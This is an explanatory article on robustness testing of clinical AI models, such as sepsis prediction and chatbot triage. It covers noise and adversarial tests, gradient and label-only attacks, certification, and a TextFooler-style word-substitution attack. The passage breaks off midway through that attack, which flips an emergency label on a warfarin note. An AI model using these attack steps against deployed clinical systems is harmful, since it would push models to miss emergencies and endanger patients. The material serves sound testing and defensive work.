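# Perturbation-based robustness testing of safety-critical language and tabular models

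## What is a perturbation test, and which kinds of input variation can it stand for?

A perturbation test deliberately changes an input to a machine-learning model and records how the output responds. The change, called a perturbation, is usually one that should make no difference, such as a typing error in a patient's message or a shift in a blood result within the laboratory instrument's margin of error. If the output changes anyway, the model has a weakness that ordinary accuracy testing can miss, because developers usually measure accuracy on data much like the training data. The method was first developed mainly for image classifiers, after researchers found that changes invisible to people made a network mislabel a photograph. Testers now also apply it to language models, which take in and produce text, and to tabular models, which turn a row of numbers and categories into a prediction.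 *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) lists healthcare, autonomous systems and financial services as fields where failures under changed inputs have serious consequences.

### Two clinical models

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that follows an infection. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, supplies a tabular model designed to predict it. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model is "gradient-boosted", meaning that it adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. For this section, its input can be simplified to one row of vital signs and laboratory values: heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, white-cell count, and lactate,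 an acid that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen.

The language model is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026. Among other things, it advises people how urgently to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The versions differed in the patient's race and sex, in obstacles to getting care, and in whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down. The model had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from lowest to highest: A ("monitor at home"), B (an appointment in the coming weeks), C (a doctor's visit in the next day or two), or D (straight to the emergency department).

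Both models are safety-critical, which means that some of their errors do far more harm than others. Advice that is not urgent enough (under-triage) can delay life-saving treatment, while advice that is too urgent (over-triage) mostly leads to an unnecessary visit. Of 64 ChatGPT Health responses to clear emergencies, 33 were under-triaged. Those 64 responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. On four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, none of the model's 128 responses were under-triaged. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao et al., July 2026) tested three general chatbots on high-risk respiratory questions and found under-triage in 8% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from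 Grok 4.1.

False alarms are less harmful than missed cases, but they still do harm. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters were sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* counted every score separately and found roughly 24 false alerts for each true one, a rate at which clinicians may start to ignore the alerts.

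### The perturbation set and its budget

Write x for an input, f(x) for the model's output and c(x) for the correct answer. Before testing anything, the tester has to say which changed versions of x count. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the first step of their method: for each data point they fixed a set of allowed perturbations. In the notation used here,

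S(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and x′ is a valid perturbation of x }

S(x) is the perturbation set, d is a distance, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest distance the test allows.

For images, Mądry and colleagues measured distance by the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ distance). Clinical values first need a common scale, because a one-unit change is large for lactate but negligible for heart rate. The tester can divide each change by a typical measurement error for that column and take the largest result as the distance. Suppose the patient's heart rate is 104 with a typical error of 3, and lactate is 2.4 with a typical error of 0.1. With ε = 1, S(x) then holds every row with a heart rate between 101 and 107 and a lactate between 2.3 and 2.5, in any combination, and likewise for the other columns. These rows form a box around the patient's values. The ℓ2 distance, or straight-line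 distance, gives a ball instead, in which one value can change by the maximum amount only if the others don't change. Text has no such natural scale, so testers usually count changed characters or words.

A perturbation can be small and still be invalid. For example, deleting two characters turns "I can't lie flat" into "I can lie flat", which changes the urgency. *RobustBlack* (2024) therefore defines the set of perturbed inputs to include only those that keep the original's true label. For clinical data, the altered input must also be possible. A patient's diastolic blood pressure, for instance, cannot be higher than their systolic pressure.

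Given a set, the tester can sample it or search it. A noise test draws changes at random and reports average performance. An adversarial test looks for a change that makes the model fail, and its search procedure is the attack: white-box if it uses the model's internals, black-box if it uses only the outputs. Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one expression:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

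Here θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct label, δ is the change added to x, and L is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on the altered inputs that the attack produces.

### What should the output do?

Testers expect most perturbations to leave the output unchanged and some to move it in a known direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought both expectations from software testing to language models, as "invariance" and "directional expectation" tests. One invariance test swapped two neighbouring letters in tweets to airlines. Five models that rate the mood of a text changed their predictions on 3.8% to 10.4% of the tweets. A directional test added a phrase such as "You are lame." and counted a failure if the predicted mood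 became more positive by over 0.1. Google's commercial model failed 34.6% of the time.

The same kind of test applies to the sepsis model. If lactate rises and every other value stays fixed, the risk score should not fall: f(x′) ≥ f(x). If it does fall, at least one of the two scores is wrong, even if nobody knows the patient's true risk. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a failure of invariance in ChatGPT Health, using a case in which a 27-year-old reports thoughts of taking a lot of pills. The system showed a crisis-line message in all 16 versions of the case, but in none of the 16 once the description also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

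Neither expectation requires labelled data, so these tests avoid the expense of labelling. But a model that answers "monitor at home" to everybody passes every invariance test, and only a comparison with correct answers reveals its errors.

### Four measures, ten patients

Four measures recur in the literature. In the formulas, N is the number of inputs, x′ᵢ is the altered version of input i, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

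- Clean accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = c(xᵢ)]
- Robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′) = c(xᵢ) for every x′ in S(xᵢ)]
- Attack success rate = Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = c(xᵢ) and f(x′ᵢ) ≠ c(xᵢ)] ÷ Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = c(xᵢ)]
- Flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

Suppose ten patients write to a triage model. To simplify the arithmetic, each perturbation set contains only two messages, the original and one rewording with the same meaning.

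| Patient | Correct level | Answer to original | Answer to rewording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D | D | right both times |
| 2 | D | D | C | right, then wrong |
| 3 | C | C | C | right both times |
| 4 | C | C | D | right, then wrong |
| 5 | C | B | C | wrong, then right |
| 6 | B | B | B | right both times |
| 7 | B | B | B | right both times |
| 8 | A | A | A | right both times |
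| 9 | A | A | A | right both times |
| 10 | A | B | C | wrong both times, differently |

Clean accuracy is 8/10, or 80%. Six patients get the right answer to both messages, so robust accuracy is 60%. The rewording made two of the eight initially correct answers wrong, so the attack success rate is 25%. Four patients (2, 4, 5 and 10) get a different answer after the rewording, so the flip rate is 40%.

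*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives the identity that relates the first three measures: robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate), here 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. It holds only when the attack success rate leaves out inputs that the model got wrong before the attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) instead divides by all samples, so the same two broken answers would give a rate of 20% rather than 25%.

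Unlike the other measures, the flip rate does not depend on whether the model's answers are correct. Patient 5 therefore counts as a flip even though the rewording corrected the answer. *The Care Label Concept* (2021) defines a version for image sequences that does not use the true label. Such differences between definitions nearly disappear when a model is highly accurate and the perturbations are small enough to preserve the true label, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out, but they remain at 80% accuracy.

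A tester who scored only the ten reworded messages would find 70% accuracy, a loss of just ten points, because patient 5's gain offsets one of the losses. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a classifier of medical papers. Under heavy word substitution, the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell by only 0.095, but the attack success rate was 25.41%.

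A realistic perturbation set is too large to test in full, and an attack that finds no failure may have searched badly. *RobustBlack* notes that exact robust accuracy is generally intractable to compute, so the accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound on it. Language models can also change their answers without any perturbation. When Xiao and colleagues sent each question twice, some days apart, the clinical content of the answers was consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 and 84.7% with Grok 4.1, though they could not rule out unannounced changes to the platforms in between. Whatever the cause, a perturbation test should account for this run-to-run variation before attributing a changed answer to rewording.

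None of the four measures reflects how serious an error is. They count the error for patient 2, an emergency sent home to wait a day or two, the same as the error for patient 4, who makes an unnecessary trip to hospital. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) accounts for severity by numbering the levels 1 to 4 and subtracting the correct level from the predicted one, so under-triage is negative. Its main outcome is under-triage among emergencies alone. For the ten patients, the number of under-triaged emergencies rises from none of two to one of two, which is much more alarming than a 25% attack success rate.

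### Robust to what?

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of robustness, but Article 15 gives no metric or threshold. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that "robustness" has no usable meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable, under which changes, and how much loss is tolerable. For example, a triage model might keep its overall accuracy when the input contains typing errors, but lose its ability to spot emergencies when a relative plays down the symptoms. Whether the model counts as robust depends on which performance measure and which input change are meant.

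*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight different meanings of "robustness" across 274 studies. The review does not sort them by test method, but their definitions mostly determine which ones a perturbation test of a finished model can assess.

| Concept | Example from the review | Can a perturbation test reach it? |
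|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | random noise in measurements, blurred images | yes |
| Missing data | a feature absent altogether | yes, by deleting values |
| Label noise | treatment decisions used as labels in place of diagnoses | no, it arises in training |
| Imbalanced data | 11% of patients died, 89% survived | no, it arises in training |
| Feature extraction and selection | image features under different ultrasound contrast | partly |
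| Model specification and learning | performance across different training settings | no, it requires retraining |
| External data and domain shift | other care settings, age groups or scanners | only where a tester can imitate the difference |
| Adversarial attacks | replaced words in clinical notes | yes |

Researchers have studied some of the eight concepts much more than others. Balendran and colleagues split the studies into 526 combinations of specialty, data, model and concept. Input perturbations made up 27% of these and imbalanced data 3%. About 90% of the adversarial work concerned deep learning on images, and only one study tested attacks on clinical notes. Balendran and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that an attack leave the input looking the same to a person, which makes sense for a scan but much less for a table. Their search ended in March 2023 and left out papers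 that only proposed a new attack, so the count is weak evidence about today's language models.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) covers much of that later period, up to September 2025. It includes 33 robustness studies of medical language models, 27 of them from 2025. The gap in text had begun to fill, but only 11 of the studies used scenarios that fully resembled a real clinical exchange. In most of the others, the tester tried to deceive the model, for instance by hiding instructions in an image or asking it to explain why a wrong answer was right. Such tests are useful for finding worst cases, but they are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a tired patient who gives an incomplete account.

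A natural shift, a difference between development and deployment data that nobody engineered, is harder still to fit into S(x). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that natural data vary in ways no distance-bounded perturbation can capture, and proposes replacing the added δ with a model of how inputs change. In the sepsis example, a new hospital may have older patients, a different blood analyser and different practices for when to order a lactate test, so many columns change together and by more than measurement error. If the tester raised ε until the box included the new hospital's rows, the box would also include patients who are sicker and should get a different score.

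## How do noise tests and adversarial tests differ?

A noise test samples the perturbation set and an adversarial test searches it, so the two can give opposite results for the same patient. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, define both as scores between 0 and 1 for a single input. In slightly simplified notation, with y for the correct answer:

- Noise score = average of 1[f(x + δ) = y] over changes δ drawn from a distribution ω
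- Adversarial score = 1 if f(x + δ) = y for every allowed δ, and 0 otherwise

Robust accuracy is the average of the second score over all inputs. A failure that occurs once in a billion draws barely lowers the first score from 1 but makes the second 0. Random testing will rarely reveal such a failure. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding it.

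### A linear score with 100 features

Suppose a risk model takes 100 features from a patient's record, each standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It multiplies each feature by 0.1 and adds the results to get a score, s(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ + … + 0.1x₁₀₀. The model raises an alert when the score passes a threshold, and one patient's score is 0.5 above it.

A noise test adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every feature. Each error typically moves the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, some up and some down, so most of the movement cancels out. The variances add up to 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, which gives the score a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise removes the alert only if it lowers the score by at least five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws.

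An adversarial test with a budget of 0.1 per feature lowers all 100 features by 0.1 at once. This reduces the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0, twice the drop needed to remove the patient's alert. The attack therefore always removes an alert that noise almost never removes.

The attack and a typical noise vector have the same Euclidean length, 0.1 × √100 = 1.0, and differ only in direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this linear case to explain why image classifiers fail under tiny changes. If n features have weights of average size m, a worst-case change of ε per feature moves the score by εmn. The effect of independent noise grows only with √n, so when all weights are equal, the attack moves the score √n times as far as the noise does.

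That factor is 10 for 100 features and about 55 for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph. It is only 2.2 for the five values in the simplified sepsis row, and it approaches 1 if a single feature has nearly all the weight. The gap measured on images may therefore be larger than the gap for a small table.

Goodfellow and colleagues also showed the effect on real data. A logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. A worst-case change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

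There are two reasons to run adversarial tests in a hospital, even though patients and nurses do not search for the worst combination of measurement errors. The first is that some people do have a reason to search. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, describe how a dishonest clinic could alter a heart recording before a model reads it, to obtain a more profitable diagnosis. The second reason, given by Carlini and colleagues, applies even when nobody has bad intentions. If a determined search of the perturbation set finds no failure, that is strong evidence that unforeseen random variation within the set will not cause one either.

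### From noise errors to the nearest failure

The two tests are linked, and for a linear model the link is exact. Let r be the straight-line distance from an input to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part has standard deviation σ however many features there are. Hence

error rate under noise = Φ(−r/σ)

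where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the example the weights form a vector of length 1, so the patient's margin of 0.5 is also the distance r, and Φ(−0.5/0.1) = Φ(−5) is the one in 3.5 million found above.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, solve the formula for the distance to the nearest error, r = −σΦ⁻¹(error rate). If a linear model errs on 1% of noisy copies of an input at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away from that input. A typical noisy copy is 1.0 away with 100 features, over four times as far, and 5.54 away with 3,072 features, more than 20 times as far.

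| Error rate under noise, σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

Cutting the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance from the input to the nearest error. A developer can therefore make a model far more reliable under noise and gain little protection against an attack.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula is an approximation for them. Ford and colleagues tested it on image classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than the formula predicted. One network for handwritten digits was a clear exception,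 because adversarial training had made it more resistant to small changes but no more resistant to noise.

Individual images can also fall far from the line. One network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, but an attack found one at 0.189. A second attack, which counted any wrong label as an error, found one at 0.024. A tester can use the formula to estimate the scale of the danger but can't treat the result as a safe distance.

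A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for any model, including the sepsis model's decision trees, but it applies to the noisy copies rather than the original input. If 1% of the copies at σ = 0.1 are errors, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. So even if the model behaves well around the original record, many of the noisy copies will be close to errors unless the error rate among them is almost zero.

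### Attacks that use gradients

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) describes how a network's decision boundary is far from a typical input in most random directions but very close in a few. An attack has to find one of those few directions. With white-box access, it can use the gradient of the loss, ∇ₓL, which shows how fast the loss rises as each feature increases.

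The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, needs one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attack computes the gradient of the loss at x, takes its sign for each feature, and moves every feature by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the example, it lowers all 100 features by 0.1. No other change within the budget raises the loss more when the score is linear, but when the boundary is curved, the gradient at x may poorly predict how the loss changes a short distance away.

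Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with curvature by taking many small steps. Mądry and colleagues write each step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)) ]

where α is the step size and Π moves any point that has left the perturbation set back to the nearest point inside it. For a box, that means clipping each feature to its allowed range. The attack starts from a random point in the set, computes the gradient there, takes a step, clips, and repeats. The tester then runs it again from other starting points and keeps the most damaging result. On the linear score the gradient is the same everywhere, so PGD ends at the same corner of the box as the one-step method.

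PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, but a higher one could exist elsewhere. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss could still exist. Their evidence comes from image networks.

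Wiedeman and Wang describe how ordinary PGD attacks on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) produced square-edged artefacts that no heart could generate. Researchers then built smoothing into the attack, and the resulting recordings looked plausible and still fooled the models. A tester who had discarded the square-edged examples as invalid might have wrongly concluded that the models were safe.

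### An attack that uses only labels

Many clinical models give testers no usable gradient. The sepsis model's score stays constant until an input value crosses a cut-off in one of its trees and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Companies that sell access to a chatbot usually let outside testers see only the chatbot's answers, so they cannot compute its gradient.

A tester could search for the smallest change that cancels a sepsis alert using HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's output label (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019, *HopSkipJumpAttack*).

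1. Start from any input with the wrong label. For images, Chen and colleagues mix in random noise until the label changes. For the sepsis model, the row of a patient without an alert would do.
2. Search the straight line between this point and the original, halving the interval each time, until the point sits just on the wrong side of the boundary.
3. Apply a batch of tiny random changes to that point, about 100 in the first round, and record the label after each. Average the changes, with a plus sign for those that keep the wrong label and a minus sign for those that restore the right one. The average approximates the gradient's direction at the boundary.
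4. Take a step in that direction, halving its length until the new point has the wrong label.
5. Return to step 2. The step has moved the point sideways as well as away from the boundary, so the next line search usually meets the boundary closer to the original.

The result depends heavily on how many queries the tester makes. On one classifier of small photographs, the median distance to the adversarial image was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. Stopping at 1,000 queries would have overstated that classifier's safety margin more than fourfold. On larger photographs, the attack was still improving when Chen and colleagues stopped it at 25,000 queries. A poor starting point can also trap the attack in a bad local minimum.

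HopSkipJump assumes that inputs can change by arbitrarily small amounts, which suits laboratory values better than words. Attacks on text instead search among substitute words and characters, and attacks on tables must keep each row's combination of values possible. HopSkipJump also relies on the model returning the same label each time it is given the same input. Carlini and colleagues found that randomness in a model's outputs was the most common reason gradient-free attacks failed, and chatbot answers also vary from run to run. A tester can repeat each query and take the majority answer, but this multiplies the number of queries.

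### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack produces an input that anyone can use to check that the model fails, but an attack can fail either because the model is robust or because the search was too weak. Carlini and colleagues wrote their guide because researchers kept confusing these two explanations, and others soon broke most of the proposed defences.

Masked gradients are a common reason that attacks miss failures. Suppose the developer of the linear model rounds its score to one decimal place before returning it. A tiny change in any feature then usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method returns the original record, and PGD stays at its starting point. The tester may report an attack success rate of 0%. But rounding barely moves the decision boundary, so lowering each feature by 0.06 still cancels the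 patient's alert. HopSkipJump would find this failure because it doesn't use the model's gradient.

Running too few steps can also make a model look more robust than it is. If PGD starts from the original record with a step size of 0.01 and stops after four steps, it has lowered each feature by at most 0.04 and the score by 0.4. The patient keeps the alert, and the model appears robust at a budget of 0.1, although eight steps would have removed the alert. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on common image datasets generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but that some models have needed a million. Black-box attacks can take over 100,000 queries.

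Their guide contains checks that can expose a weak attack:

| Check | Expected result | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | success rate stays the same | the search stopped too early |
| Increase the budget ε | success rate rises | the attack has an error |
| Remove the budget altogether | attack succeeds on every input | the tester has applied the attack incorrectly |
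| Compare PGD with the one-step method | PGD succeeds more often | PGD has an error or poor settings |
| Compare with an attack that needs no gradient | the gradient attack succeeds more often | masked gradients |
| Try at least 10,000 random changes per input | the gradient attack succeeds more often | the gradient attack is too weak |

The last check uses a noise test to check the result of an adversarial test. Ford and colleagues showed that it would have caught real mistakes. They tested several published defences for image classifiers that later work had shown to rely on masked gradients, including methods that compressed or randomly resized the image. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. By the noise-to-distance relation, a defence that moved the boundary further away should usually have improved it.

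Carlini and colleagues call their list of checks neither necessary nor sufficient, so passing them all doesn't prove that a model is robust. They insist that the tester also design an attack for the particular model, with full knowledge of how its defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applies that advice to a set of published defences. It looks for reasons why each might still be vulnerable, then builds an attack around them. It also cautions that a broken evaluation doesn't make the underlying technique worthless.

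Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that is robust within a simple distance budget may not be robust to realistic threats, but that a model that isn't robust within that budget almost certainly won't be robust to realistic threats either. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is less certain for patient records, because an attack restricted only by distance may succeed with a combination of values that no patient could have.

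### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

Proving that no allowed change to an input can succeed is one way to end the contest between attacks and defences. Exact proofs require too much computation for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by building a new model, g, from the original model, f. For each input, g makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, runs f on each copy, and returns the most frequent answer.

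Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the input can then move. If f gives its most frequent answer A with probability at least p_A, and every other answer with probability at most p_B, then g returns A after any change with a straight-line length below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

With only two possible answers, such as alert and no alert, R simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.1 and p_A = 0.99, R is about 0.23.

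R is the same number as in the noise-to-distance relation because the worst case is a model with a linear boundary. Among all models that return A on 99% of the noisy copies, the one that loses its majority soonest as the input moves has a linear boundary perpendicular to the movement. After a move of length d, its probability of returning A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Any other model with the same p_A is at least as likely to return A after the same move. The relation is only approximate for f when its boundary is curved, but the guarantee for g holds for any model f.

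In practice the developer has to estimate p_A from a sample. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies give an alert, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least about 0.976, which reduces R to 0.20. Larger radii require more copies. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000, even if they all give the same answer. More noise allows a larger radius, but f then makes more mistakes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, noise of σ = 0.25 gave 67% ordinary accuracy, and 49% of images were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, ordinary accuracy fell to 44%, and only 12% of images had a certificate at radius 3.0.

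Certifying a clinical model this way has several limits. The guarantee covers g, so the hospital would have to run the smoothed model instead of the original. It applies only to inputs that have already been certified, so each new patient needs a new calculation. The radius also allows less change per feature when many features change at once. With 100 features, R = 0.23 allows a change of 0.23 in one feature, but only 0.023 in each if all of them change equally. Finally, the guarantee means that the model's answer stays the same within the radius, which is desirable only if the correct answer stays the same there too.

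Text and categories pose a more basic difficulty. Adding 0.1 to a standardised lactate value makes sense, but adding 0.1 to a patient's sex or to the word "chest" does not. A developer could add noise to the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words, but most points in the certified ball would then correspond to no actual sentence. Most rewordings would also fall outside the ball, because they change the number and order of words. Cohen and colleagues suspect that other kinds of noise would yield guarantees for other perturbation sets. For text, the noise would have to be random edits, and a guarantee would need its own proof and cover only edits of that kind.

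### Between the average and the worst case

Recent work on "probabilistic robustness" requires models to answer correctly under most allowed changes instead of all of them. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes adversarial testing, which checks whether a failure exists within the budget or how large the budget can grow before one appears, from probabilistic testing, which estimates how likely a failure is when changes follow a stated distribution. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* presents probabilistic robustness as a compromise between training on ordinary data, which gives accurate but brittle models, and adversarial training, which gives robust but conservative ones.

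A noise test's result depends on the assumed distribution of errors, and the usual assumption that errors are independent can be badly wrong. For the patient whose score is 0.5 above the threshold, the errors in the 100 features might have a pairwise correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because one analyser reads slightly low on many tests. Each feature's error would still have a standard deviation of 0.1, but the errors would cancel less. The score's variance would rise from 0.01 to 0.01 × (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 0.109, and its standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.33. The chance of losing the alert would rise from one in 3.5 million to about 6.5%. If the errors were perfectly correlated, it would be 31%.

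Wang and colleagues tackle the problem by searching over distributions. Their measure takes a family of plausible noise distributions, all within the same budget, and reports the model's accuracy under the most damaging one. They prove that the result always lies between the other two:

adversarial robustness ≤ worst-distribution robustness ≤ robustness under any one distribution in the family

If the family includes every possible distribution of changes, the average result under the worst distribution equals the result under the worst change, because one distribution puts all its weight on that change. The tester must therefore still decide which distributions are plausible. For a blood test, this means finding out how errors in different values are correlated, for example by measuring the same samples repeatedly on different machines.

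Training shows a similar asymmetry between the two kinds of robustness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods across 229 image models. Adversarial training usually improved performance under random changes too, in most cases more than methods designed for that purpose. Those methods kept more of the model's accuracy on unaltered images but left it less resistant to attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues had found much earlier that training on noise of the same size as an attack gave little protection. Against the fast gradient sign method, a network with ordinary training had an error rate of 89.4%. Noise training left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit from noise training, but they used much stronger noise. The linear example suggests why stronger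 noise helps, since independent noise has to be about √n times as large as an attack to move the score equally far.

Adversarial training doesn't protect against every natural change. In Ford and colleagues' tests, it helped with blur and noise but reduced accuracy on the most severe contrast changes from 85% to 55%.

An average can also be alarming by itself. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested two networks that sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes. The smaller network was right on 90.68% of clean images but had a probabilistic robustness of only 40.20% under motion blur. The larger one was more accurate on clean images but scored almost the same under blur, at 40.74%. Blur changes neighbouring pixels together, so its effects don't cancel out as those of independent noise do. These percentages do not predict accuracy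 in a pathology laboratory. The types of blur came from general computer-vision research, and a prediction would also require data on how often and how badly the laboratory's images are blurred.

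## What do text attack toolkits measure?

Most attacks on text search among substitute words or characters. By 2020 researchers had published many attacks, each with its own code and its own rules about which changes were allowed. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt 16 of them in one open-source toolkit, so that testers could run them all against the same model. In the paper's opening example, a classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. After an attack replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

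Testers usually report the result as an attack success rate. This rate depends at least as much on which substitutes the attack is allowed to use as on the model.

### Four components

TextAttack builds every attack from four parts. The table shows them for TextFooler, a widely used attack that Di Jin and colleagues published in 2019.

| Component | Purpose | In TextFooler | Other options in the toolkit |
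|---|---|---|---|
| Goal function | decides whether the attack has succeeded | any wrong label | one chosen wrong label; a translation with no words in common with the original output |
| Transformation | proposes changed texts | swap a word for one of its 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding | thesaurus synonyms; words a language model predicts for the gap; deleted, swapped or look-alike characters |
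| Constraints | reject unsuitable changes | word similarity of at least 0.5, same part of speech, sentence similarity of at least 0.84 | a grammar checker; a limit on how many words or characters change |
| Search method | decides what to try, and in which order | most important word first | beam search; genetic algorithms |

An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. Word similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. TextFooler uses a "counter-fitted" embedding, whose designers made the lists for synonyms more similar and the lists for antonyms less similar. To compare passages, the attack uses a sentence encoder, which turns each passage into one list.

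The transformation and the constraints together define the perturbation set S(x). The toolkit has no reference label for a changed text, so it treats the original label as correct for any text that satisfies the constraints.

### An attack on one clinical sentence

Suppose a nurse types this note after a phone call:

"Patient taking warfarin 5 mg daily slipped this morning, bumped her left temple, feels well and denies headache."

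Warfarin is a strong blood thinner, so even a mild knock to the head can cause serious bleeding. In this example, the clinic sends every patient on warfarin who hits their head to the emergency department, but lets patients without symptoms stay at home if they take no blood thinner. A classifier gives the note a 0.81 probability of being an emergency, above the cut-off of 0.5. The numbers and substitutes below are invented, but the steps are TextFooler's.

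1. **Rank the words.** The attack deletes one word at a time and records how far the emergency probability falls. Deleting "temple" lowers it by 0.26, "warfarin" by 0.21, "bumped" by 0.11 and "left" by 0.01. The attack leaves very common words such as "and" alone.
2. **Propose substitutes.** It starts with "temple". The embedding comes from general English, so the nearest neighbours are words like "shrine" and "church".
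3. **Filter.** It discards candidates that fail any of the constraints.
4. **Query the model.** It tries each remaining candidate in the sentence. None changes the label, so it keeps the one that lowers the probability most, "shrine", which brings it down to 0.64.
5. **Move to the next word.** It repeats steps 2 to 4 for "warfarin", with the results below.
6. **Stop when the label flips.** If several candidates flip it, the attack keeps the one with the highest sentence similarity.

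| Substitute for "warfarin" | Word similarity | Emergency probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coumadin | 0.86 | 0.63 | label unchanged |
| heparin | 0.71 | 0.57 | label unchanged |
| aspirin | 0.62 | 0.34 | label flips |
| rodenticide | 0.44 | not tested | below the 0.5 limit |

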